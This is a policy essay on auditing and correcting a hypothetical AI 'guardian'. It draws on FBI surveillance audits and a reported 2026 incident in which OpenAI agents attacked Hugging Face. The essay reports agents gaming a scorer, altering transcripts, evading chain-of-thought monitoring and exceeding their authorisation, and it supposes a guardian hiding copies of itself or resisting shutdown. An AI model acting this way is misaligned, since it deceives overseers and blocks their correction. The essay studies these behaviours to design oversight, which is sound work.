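Compliance appears to have improved. In an early internal audit after its reforms of 2021 and 2022, the FBI found that 96% of searches followed the rules, which HSToday describes as a 14% improvement on its first audit. The Inspector General put the rate for searches for Americans at 98.6% in the year to April 2025. An official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9%. The audits did not all cover the same kinds of search, so these figures show only a rough trend.

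Prior approval probably helped reduce improper searches. Auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches in large batches from 2019 to 2021. After September 2023, when the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch, they found only two that failed the standard. PCLOB, a US government privacy board, also credits prior approval with reducing breaches. But the FBI made so many changes within a few years that the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each one.

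The number of searches for Americans also fell by 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers*. Some FBI and Justice Department staff told the Inspector General that they feared employees were avoiding searches they ought to run, and so might miss threats. Part of the reason may be that employees expect auditors to question them about each search. A guardian that learned to avoid audits might start ignoring real attacks, which is another reason for auditors to sample its decisions not to act.

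An office at the Justice Department and another inside the FBI separately reviewed every recorded search for an American. Comparing their findings could in principle show how many breaches each office missed. The Inspector General considered a direct comparison impractical because the offices check against different rules and each can influence what the other finds. Two teams auditing an enforcing AI should therefore apply the same standard and record their verdicts before they talk to each other.

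Errors also tended to come from the same source. One employee who relied on outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of the 66 searches for Americans that staff had labelled as searches for someone else. If auditors find one improper act by the guardian, they should next examine other decisions by the same model version under the same instructions.

### Decisions missing from the log

An audit of every recorded search still misses searches that nobody recorded. The Inspector General reported in 2025 that a filtering tool in the FBI's main system had generated searches that the FBI did not track. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court signed a ruling on such filters on 17 March 2026 but had not released it by late October. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* says the court reportedly found that narrowing results to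 one American's messages counted as a search for that person. Analysts had done this without the approval, written justification or records that the law requires.

The fact sheet with the 98.9% figure came out eight days later. It covers searches that the FBI had identified as searches for Americans, so it could be accurate and still leave out the filtered searches. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece, argues that neither the audits nor the official count included them. The number of filtered searches is not publicly known. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed the ruling.

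The surveillance law lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because the law allows it until the court's latest yearly authorisation expires, as WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) explains. That authorisation runs until 17 March 2027. In November 2026, Congress was still arguing over renewal, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in April that would add a monthly ODNI review of every FBI search for an American's information, but the Senate voted against taking it up.

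The guardian's auditors should therefore draw one sample from the decision records, to check that each freeze happened as the guardian described it. They should draw another from the computing centres' own shutdown logs, to check that each shutdown the guardian caused has a decision record. If 300 randomly chosen shutdowns all had decision records, the rule of three would put the share of unrecorded shutdowns below about 1%.

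## What access and skill do reviewers need?

Auditors who choose the right decisions to examine can still fail if they can't see or understand the evidence behind them. The closest real case of outsiders judging why AI agents acted as they did is the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

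### What three investigators found in six days

OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had these messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their raw chains of thought.

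Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they were looking for another way to pass. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. Before the investigators reported, the usual explanation, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, was that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their exercises.

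In their attack, the agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make. Someone who knew the scorer made no such check but had not read the agents' reasoning would have struggled to explain the attack.

The evidence about motive is weaker than the headline suggests. An AI tool assigned one or more motives to each of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. The investigators thought these two motives were often hard to separate, and they had no time to check the labels carefully.

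The agents had also altered about 7% of the transcripts, so some entries misdescribed what the agents had done. Every alteration the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

They learned of the alterations only on their third visit, when OpenAI gave them far more data.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
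| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | How agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | How the main projects developed, and that agents had altered some transcripts |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could match only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in their set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that this first set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. With the final set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and the probable author of six more.

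A guardian's reviewers should run the same kind of test before drawing conclusions. Otherwise, they could write a careful report based on only a third of the evidence.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or OpenAI's planned fixes. It also did not examine whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

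OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important removals not disclosed in the text, and they stated that it had not.

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was not the same as releasing the logs. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any data, and called for mandatory independent audits. He also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. Investigators focusing on one message board and about one week were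 unlikely to find those posts.

Wijk and colleagues addressed this kind of criticism in their report. OpenAI had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions and invited them back twice when the data proved incomplete. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admitted a conflict of interest, because they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

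The researchers' account of the week they studied seems fairly reliable, because they measured how complete their data was. But they could not choose which week to study. A guardian's reviewers would need to choose the dates themselves, because a guardian allowed to set them could leave out the vote.

The terms were still an improvement on earlier ones. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on another model under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published account. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's earlier work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as an audit, because METR had neither the right to disclose its findings nor enough access.

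According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should allow outsiders to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR says this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations first to establish the basic facts quickly.

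### A ladder of access

These kinds of access form a ladder, and each level lets a reviewer answer a harder question about purpose.

| Level of access | Question about the freeze that it helps to answer | Did the Hugging Face investigators have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Does the stated reason fit the known facts? | Yes |
| Full records | Did the guardian treat similar threats alike, and did it look up the voting date? | Nearly, by the third visit |
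| Raw reasoning | Did it write about the vote? | Yes |
| Ability to rerun the model | Would it have frozen the centre if the freeze could not affect the vote? | Not for the main model |
| Internal activations | Did it represent the vote without writing about it? | They did not report using any |
| Training history | Where did the aim come from, and which other models might share it? | No |

AI developers already publish some summaries. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence about an AI's motives that a developer should report. This includes "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, logs of actual misbehaviour, and findings from examining the model's internals. But the paper notes that developers have a lot of discretion over what they include. A reviewer who had only the summary of a freeze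 could spot a contradiction in the summary, but would not know what its author had left out.

An update can make raw reasoning less useful to investigators and to live monitors. Blumenthal notes that researchers OpenAI relied on for the Hugging Face investigation have warned that technical changes in GPT-6 Astra could make similar investigations harder. Before each update to a guardian, the developer should have to show that reviewers can still investigate a set of test cases.

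Being able to rerun the model matters most for the purpose test, as AISI's replays showed. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also prevents anyone from testing why the model acted. It would be better to suspend a guardian and keep an exact copy that reviewers could run on isolated machines.

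Replays might reveal that a guardian is biased, but only its training history could show where the bias came from. For example, training might have rewarded the guardian for keeping the framework stable, and the guardian might have learned to treat votes on amendments as threats. Reviewers who knew this could check whether a replacement guardian would have the same bias.

Few cases would need all six levels, but the reviewers should decide when a case needs the next level, because a guardian's developer has reasons to stop them early.

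### Law, engineering and local knowledge

Reviewers need legal judgement because the same facts can lead to different verdicts under different legal tests. Suppose a rule prohibited agents from attacking Hugging Face to obtain solutions or earlier records, but not to learn about the scorer. If the AI tool's labels were right, 89 of the 100 agents had some improper purpose, but it was the main purpose for only about 30. The labels could not show how many would fail the "but for" test.

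Reviewers also need technical skill, sometimes just to establish the sequence of events. OpenAI's transcripts lacked the time of each action. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A similar calculation might show whether the guardian drafted the freeze order before it found the alert.

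Reviewers also need local knowledge, which is easier to overlook. The investigators at first thought that a word used throughout the messages was the name of a project phase. On their third visit they learned that it referred to an agent. Reviewers who don't know the frozen community could make similar mistakes, such as not realising that one of the machines holds the voter list or that traffic always rises during voter registration.

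One person is unlikely to have all three kinds of knowledge. A panel for the guardian could combine judicial and technical experience, as the Dutch commission does, and add people who know the communities involved. They should work on the case together, because if the engineer just gave the lawyer a conclusion such as "the threat was credible", the lawyer would have no way to question it.

### Why human reviewers defer to machines

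People who supervise automated systems often fail to correct them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight. He concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty systems look legitimate.

The order in which reviewers see the evidence can also affect their judgement. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making up their minds. A reviewer of the freeze should therefore examine the evidence of an attack and record a provisional view before reading the guardian's stated reason.

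That would not help reviewers who have too much to read. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They called such tools "often-unreliable" and checked what they could, but still had to defer to them to a substantial extent. The tool left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators were experts who distrusted the tool, so telling reviewers to be sceptical is unlikely to be enough.

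### The case for AI-assisted review

The investigators considered a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible in the time they had. Their transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if the transcripts had averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would have needed about 40 years to read them all.

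AI can also help people judge arguments. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about texts that the judges could not read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For the freeze, one system could argue that the guardian acted because of the attack and the other that it acted because of the vote, with both citing the decision record.

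Another approach is to train a model to criticise work. OpenAI researchers (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that such models caught more errors in computer code than paid human reviewers. The models also reported errors that didn't exist, but people working with them reported fewer of these than the models did alone.

These results may not fully apply to reviews of purpose. The debate questions had known answers, as did many of the coding errors, which people had inserted deliberately, but reviewers have no known answer about the guardian's motives to check against. If the guardian considered the vote but the decision record doesn't show it, both sides in a debate could miss it.

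### When the assistant shares the guardian's faults

The Hugging Face investigation also gives the best evidence against relying on AI assistants. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, and about 5% of the agents they were investigating ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The assistant's summary did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second assistant review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it. An assistant reviewing the guardian might similarly accept that a freeze was proper because the guardian's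 other copies had agreed to it.

The investigators did not catch the assistant lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The problem can be serious even without deliberate deception. Suppose a guardian commits 20 improper acts, and two assistants each review all of them and miss 30%. If their mistakes are independent, about two of the acts will get past both assistants, compared with six if the assistants are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes.

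Reviewers should therefore use models from different developers, and avoid the guardian's own model for anything that requires judgement. This would help less if the developers trained their models on much the same data. Planted test cases could measure how much each assistant or human reviewer misses. The investigators had a few such tests without planting any cases. Their first search for deception missed the altered transcripts, and a later search designed to find them still missed several known cases.

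The assistant should point to the exact passages behind each claim, so that a person can read them and disagree. If it gives only a verdict, a busy reviewer will probably accept it. Reviewers should also sample the records that the assistant set aside.

### Appointment, funding and tenure

A guardian's reviewers should be drawn at random from a pool rather than chosen by its developer. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* describes a bill from six members of the US House of Representatives that would require independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department to audit the security of the most powerful models. Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but companies that could choose among accredited auditors might prefer those with a reputation for leniency.

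Funding is a separate source of pressure. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it depended on OpenAI for access but not for a fee. The reviewers of a guardian would need a legal right to both money and access. The communities could fix the budget several years ahead, so nobody could cut it after an unwelcome finding. The budget should also cover computing. At the investigators' rate of roughly $300 in credits per transcript, examining 1,000 decisions would cost about $300,000, though most of the guardian's records would probably be much shorter.

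Reviewers also need time. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and another spent three weeks testing OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both projects found new vulnerabilities. Six days was short by comparison, and the subject was much more complicated.

A reviewer who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides on it. Single, non-renewable terms of perhaps six years would remove that reason, and staggering them would prevent all the experienced reviewers from leaving at once. The communities should be able to dismiss reviewers for misconduct, but not for their verdicts. Over a long term, reviewers may come to trust the guardian they work with too much, so they could rotate between kinds of case to reduce this risk.

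### Secrets and rival communities

Reviewers can't publish everything they see, because the guardian's records would help anyone planning an attack. But secrecy can hide embarrassing facts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of redacting "many important details" from its own report on the Hugging Face incident. The public can't tell whether such redactions protect security or spare the company embarrassment.

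Delaney and colleagues suggest splitting developers' reports into a public summary of how the AI behaves and a confidential part for regulators about protection against dishonest staff. A similar split would suit the guardian. The public part could give the verdict on the freeze, the reviewers' methods and the subject of anything they withheld. To remove more, the guardian's developer should have to persuade a judge who had read the full version.

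Giving reviewers more access also makes them a target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. The guardian's reviewers could reduce this risk by working on isolated machines at the custodians' sites instead of keeping their own copies.

Reviewers from the affected communities are the hardest to choose well. Someone from the frozen community would know what the freeze disrupted, and someone from the community under threat would know how serious the attack looked. But each also has a reason to favor a particular verdict and might pass secrets to their own community. If each always voted for their own side on a five-member panel that decides by majority, their votes would cancel out and the three neutral members would decide. If the panel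 had to be unanimous, either of them could block a verdict.

Finding three neutral members may be difficult when one community is unpopular. If 70% of the people in the pool came from communities hostile to it, a random draw of three would produce a hostile majority 78% of the time. Each side should therefore be able to reject some candidates before the draw. The two communities with a stake in the case could also contribute what they know without voting. Each could name an advocate who sees the secret evidence and questions the guardian's account, but is barred from telling anyone in their own community what it contains.

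## What can a reviewer do about an improper purpose?

Suppose a review panel concludes that the guardian froze the computing centre to spoil the vote, but by then the machines are running again and the community has voted. The panel still has several remedies, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Demand fresh reasons | Gaps in the decision record | The harm, or a false reason |
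| Annul the freeze | Its legal effects, and any hours still to run | The hours already lost |
| Reverse the effects and compensate | Financial losses, and sometimes the vote | Effects that nobody can trace |
| Destroy what the freeze yielded | The guardian's access to data it should not have | Whatever it has already learned from the data |
| Suspend the power to freeze | The risk of another improper freeze, for a time | The protection that communities lose meanwhile |
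| Require prior authorisation for similar freezes | The lack of an outside check | Hidden aims behind a convincing request |
| Narrow the mandate | Vague wording or excessive power | Abuse of the powers that remain |
| Retrain or replace the guardian | The tendency that led to the freeze | Doubt about whether the tendency has gone |
| Shut the guardian down | The risk of any further abuse | The loss of all its protection |

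Suspension comes before prior authorisation because it can be short and gives the panel time to arrange something more lasting. Demanding fresh reasons is the weakest remedy. The guardian's new answers may show that it misread its mandate, but the panel should still judge the freeze on the original reason.

### After the vote

Annulling a freeze has practical consequences even after the freeze has ended. The guardian could no longer cite the freeze as evidence that the community is dangerous, and the community could claim compensation and ask for a new vote.

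Whether to vote again depends partly on the margin of defeat and how many people couldn't vote. Suppose the amendment failed by 250 votes and the freeze stopped 400 people from voting. At least 326 of those 400 would have had to support the amendment for it to pass. If it had failed by 50 votes, 226 would have been enough. The freeze may also have changed the votes of people who did reach the polls, because the guardian had publicly alleged that someone at the centre was preparing an attack.

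The panel should publish its findings on these points and let the community decide whether to hold a new vote. Otherwise, the reviewers would gain a power over votes much like the one the guardian abused.

The guardian has no money of its own, so someone else would have to pay any compensation. If ten communities contributed equally to a common fund, the frozen community would pay a tenth of its own compensation. Charging the developer would avoid this and give the developer a reason to prevent improper freezes, but also a reason to contest every finding. Communities should receive compensation for any unnecessary freeze, whatever the guardian's purpose, so that reviewers do not have to find an improper purpose in order to help someone who has suffered a loss.

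The guardian may also have copied data from the frozen machines. Destroying the data at once, as the Dutch services must after an unlawful emergency operation, could remove the community's best evidence. The custodians could instead take the data away from the guardian immediately, keep a sealed copy until any appeal ends, and then destroy it. If the developer had already trained the guardian on the data, it would also have to restore a version from before that training.

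### Sending the decision back

When a court annuls an official's decision, it often sends the matter back to the official to decide again. The official may then reach the same result with a better reason, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did after *Chenery*.

The guardian could do this much faster. If the panel annulled the freeze because the alert was too weak, the guardian could find a stronger alert and freeze the centre again within five minutes. It would also know from the ruling what kind of reason the panel wanted, so each annulment could make the next improper freeze harder to detect.

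A short ban on repeating the act would help, with an exception if an outside reviewer has accepted new evidence. The ban should cover anything that keeps the voting machines offline, because the guardian could otherwise cut the centre's network connection instead of freezing the centre.

The panel could also send the decision to a fresh copy of the guardian that sees the evidence of an attack but not the vote, the community's name or the earlier ruling. If the copy would freeze the centre, a reviewer could approve a new freeze on that evidence. Otherwise, the original guardian shouldn't get a second attempt. The copy may still share the original's faults, such as overrating certain kinds of traffic, but it could not target a vote it did not know about.

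### Matching the remedy to the finding

| Finding | Suitable first remedies | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Honest misreading | Annul, compensate, clarify the mandate and recheck decisions that relied on the misreading | Retrain if the guardian keeps applying the old reading |
| Single improper freeze | Annul, compensate and require prior authorisation for similar freezes | Suspend the power if replays show that the freeze was not a rare event |
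| Pattern of improper freezes | Suspend the power, narrow the mandate and compensate earlier victims | Retrain or replace if the cause lies in the model |
| Concealed aim | Suspend every power that depends on the guardian's judgement | Replace it, or shut it down if no trustworthy replacement exists |

The panel should be more suspicious of a single improper freeze by an AI than of one by a human official, because all the guardian's copies may share whatever led to it. The panel should therefore replay the decision many times before calling the freeze isolated.

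Requiring prior authorisation for long freezes just before votes would take little staff time. If seven long freezes a year fell in the week before a vote, reviewing them at the Dutch rate of 5.2 hours each would take about 36 hours. Suspending all long freezes for 30 days would be much more disruptive. At 100 long freezes a year, it would block about eight, and most of those would probably be responses to real attacks.

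Milder remedies, such as requiring approval or narrowing the mandate, are less effective when a guardian conceals its aim. A guardian that lies about its purpose can also lie in its requests for approval, and it can comply fully with a narrower mandate while using its remaining powers to pursue the same aim.

### Can a penalty deter an AI?

An AI has no career to lose, so the consequences of its failures fall on the people and institutions around it, as DeBardeleben argues. He does not count changing the AI afterwards as a penalty, because that alters a product, unlike a sanction, which alters an official's own future.

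He considers the reply that nobody expects an autopilot or a medical device to be accountable either, because the law holds its makers and users responsible. He thinks this is partly right. Liability gives an organisation good reasons to prevent harm, but it cannot stop a bad act at the moment the AI chooses it. The organisation has to act on those reasons by building controls that work before the act.

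Annulment can end a freeze, prior authorisation can prevent the next one, and retraining may remove the tendency behind both. These remedies correct and restrict the guardian, so they could help even if the threat of punishment didn't deter it.

Deterrence might still work on a guardian that plans ahead to achieve a goal. Suppose it values blocking the amendment at 10 points a year, and reviewers have a 50% chance of detecting the improper freeze. If they detect it, a second vote passes the amendment two months late. The guardian gains 10 points if reviewers miss the freeze and about 1.7 if they detect it, for an average of 5.8. So taking away most of the gain isn't enough to deter the guardian, and it would also have to lose something it values.

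Threatening such a loss creates another danger. DeBardeleben warns that an AI with a strong interest in its own continued operation might hide its defects or resist shutdown. The guardian might do this even if it didn't care about itself. If it wanted to protect the framework and believed that nobody else could, it might treat suspension as a threat to the framework.

The guardian would have less reason to hide its abuses if reviewers responded more lightly to those it reported. If it lost 10 points when reviewers caught it and 2 when it confessed, confessing would be the better choice only if the chance of getting caught was above 20%. Randomly auditing 1% of decisions would leave the chance far below that.

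### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also act on a model's tendency without proving the motive behind any particular act. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in some respects but fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on telling users what work it had done.

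The model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The developer of a guardian would face the same trade-off. A guardian trained to persist against attackers might extend freezes without permission, while one trained to respect its limits might abandon a community halfway through an attack.

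The decision shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a more capable system because of how it behaves. But OpenAI was judging its own product with its own tests, and it already had GPT-6 Astra in use. The faults mostly concerned permission, not purpose, although a guardian that misreported its work would make the purpose test harder to apply. Withdrawing a guardian already in service would be harder because communities would be relying on it. Its developer should keep an earlier approved version ready, as long as that version does not have the same fault.

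OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some evaluations.

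These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not measure how much OpenAI improved on the model it had shelved. But they suggest that a replacement can bring new problems or make old ones worse. thezvi argues that similar scores may even mean safety is getting worse, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve.

The same uncertainty would affect a retrained guardian. If it never froze a centre because of a vote in 300 replays, the rule of three would put its rate of doing so in replays below about 1%. But that would be weak evidence about its real decisions if it recognised the replays and behaved well only to pass. Transformer, a publication about AI, raised this concern about GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests. Reviewers should keep prior authorisation in place after retraining and relax it only as evidence from real decisions builds up.

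### Capturing the guardian through its reviewers

Reviewers who can correct a guardian can also control it, and they may do so for an improper purpose of their own. A community planning an attack could persuade friendly reviewers to suspend the guardian the night before. Reviewers could also retrain the guardian to ignore one community's attacks, or threaten to shut it down unless it favoured their allies.

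Governments already have some power of this kind. DeBardeleben describes how the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. The restriction concerned access to powerful capabilities and did not depend on a finding that the models had misbehaved. Each of a guardian's powers should have a separate switch, so that reviewers can suspend one without removing all the protection the guardian provides. Reviewers should have to publish a finding before they use a switch.

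Splitting the power to correct the guardian would make capture harder. One body could investigate the freeze and another could choose the remedy. If the remedy was retraining, a separate team would train the guardian and another would test it on cases the trainers had not seen. The testers could swap the communities' names in otherwise identical cases to check whether the new version favoured anyone. The custodians would install the new version only after both teams had approved it. A faction that controlled all these bodies could still capture the guardian, but it would need many more people to cooperate and keep quiet.

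Requiring a supermajority makes it harder for a faction to impose a remedy but easier for it to block one. Suppose a panel has nine members and a faction has an independent 20% chance of controlling each of them. If a remedy needs five votes, the faction has a 2% chance of being able to impose one alone and the same chance of being able to block one. If it needs seven, the chance of imposing one falls to 0.03%, but the chance of blocking one rises to 26%, because three members are now enough. A real faction would probably concentrate on the members who were easiest to influence, so all these figures may be too low.

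Five votes might be enough to suspend one power for 14 days, while a longer suspension, retraining or shutdown would need seven. If only five or six members wanted to retrain the guardian, prior authorisation could remain in force until the members settled the matter. This would make it hard for a faction to take control of the guardian, or to protect one it already controlled.

A time limit reduces the damage from a bad suspension, but attackers may need only a few hours. During a suspension, a program following rules approved in advance could still freeze any machine that two independent sensors had linked to an attack. The panel should also have to give new evidence for each extension, or it could turn a 14-day suspension into a permanent one.

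A suspension can depend on conditions as well as dates. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident while it strengthened its safeguards. It held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August once it had met new safety and security requirements. OpenAI chose those requirements itself. When a guardian is suspended, the panel should publish the conditions at the start, and a different body should decide whether the developer has met them, so that the panel cannot keep adding new ones.

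An appeal to different reviewers can correct mistakes and bias. A Dutch court, for example, annulled one of the TIB's refusals. The communities the guardian protects should have a right to appeal, since they could suffer most from a wrongful suspension. Urgent restrictions should usually stay in force during the appeal, but the panel should delay anything it could not undo, such as destroying data.

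The panel should publish its reasons and the number of votes on each side so that outsiders can notice favouritism. Naming who voted which way could help a faction reward or threaten members, but the panel could publish the names after their terms end. There should also be a waiting period between publishing a new guardian version's test results and installing it, so that communities can object.

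### When the finding is wrong

Some findings of improper purpose will be wrong, and the more severe the remedy, the more a mistake could cost. If *B* is the harm that a remedy prevents when the finding is right, and *C* is the harm it causes when the finding is wrong, the remedy is worth imposing when the probability that the finding is right exceeds

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose requiring prior authorisation prevents four times as much harm when the finding is right as it causes when the finding is wrong. The requirement is then justified if the finding is more than 20% likely to be right. If a shutdown causes four times as much harm when the finding is wrong as it prevents when the finding is right, the threshold is 80%. In the earlier example of two-stage monitoring, about 24% of the flags that survived human review were right. That probability would justify requiring prior authorisation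 for similar acts while reviewers investigated, but not a shutdown.

A wrongful finding can also do harm through training. If the panel mistakes a proper freeze for an attempt to spoil a vote and the developer trains the guardian on that verdict, the guardian may learn to ignore real attacks just before votes. The developer should wait until any appeal is over before using a verdict in training, and should keep the previous version of the guardian as a backup. A backup can't make up for the protection a community lost in the meantime, so victims of a wrongful suspension should have the same right to compensation as victims of an improper freeze.

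### If the guardian resists

A remedy is effective only to the extent that the reviewers can impose it. The guardian could formally comply but find another way to take the voting machines offline. More seriously, it might hide copies of itself, tamper with its retraining or threaten to leave a community undefended.

Tampering could be hard to notice. The safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra lists ways an AI that helps with research could corrupt later models, such as altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about experiments. The guardian should therefore have no part in retraining itself, choosing the tests or deciding whether it has passed.

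DeBardeleben recommends keeping the means of stopping an AI outside the AI itself and testing under stress whether its changes can still be undone. For the guardian, the custodians could stop issuing receipts, and people at the computing centre could restart the machines by hand. The communities should practise these steps several times a year, sometimes with the guardian's communications cut off, and have another body ready to defend them.

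If the guardian resisted suspension, the panel should treat this as a separate finding, even if the original freeze was proper. A guardian that blocks a mistaken suspension could block a correct one too. The panel should withdraw the guardian's powers before investigating the original dispute.

That plan fails if the guardian is strong enough to keep its powers without the custodians, the operators or anyone else. The panel could then publish its findings but not enforce them. The communities would have to make sure they could switch the guardian off before giving it the power to shut down anything of theirs.

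## Which decisions should get which kind of review?

The guardian makes 100,000 decisions a year, too many to review each one in every possible way, so the mandate has to match kinds of decision to kinds of review. Economists have studied a similar choice about dangerous activities. A government can regulate a factory before it causes harm, or let people sue it afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

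These considerations conflict for the guardian. It has no money to pay for harm it causes, and an audit of 1% of its decisions would miss most abuses. Both are reasons to stop improper acts beforehand. But the guardian usually knows far more about a threat than a reviewer who must decide before the act begins, and auditors can save money by examining only a sample of decisions afterward.

Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* argues that lawsuits have a further cost advantage. Courts examine conduct only if harm occurs, so they can afford to examine it in more detail. That advantage is smaller when reviewing a guardian, because some of its victims would never know they had reason to complain.

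*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) uses a mathematical model of accidents and finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, while people who might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay have too little reason to be careful. The model assumes that the prospect of paying influences behaviour, which may not be true of a guardian. An audit of the guardian is useful mainly because it can lead to compensation and prevent later abuses.

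### The three kinds of review compared

| | Prior authorisation | Live monitoring | After-the-fact audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of purpose available | The plan, the stated reason and the supporting evidence | The same, plus the guardian's conduct and the first effects | The full record, the outcome and patterns across decisions |
| Delay | Minutes to weeks before the act can start | None, unless the monitor pauses the act | None |
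| Cost per decision | About €466 | About €5, plus computing | About €5 with a 1% sample |
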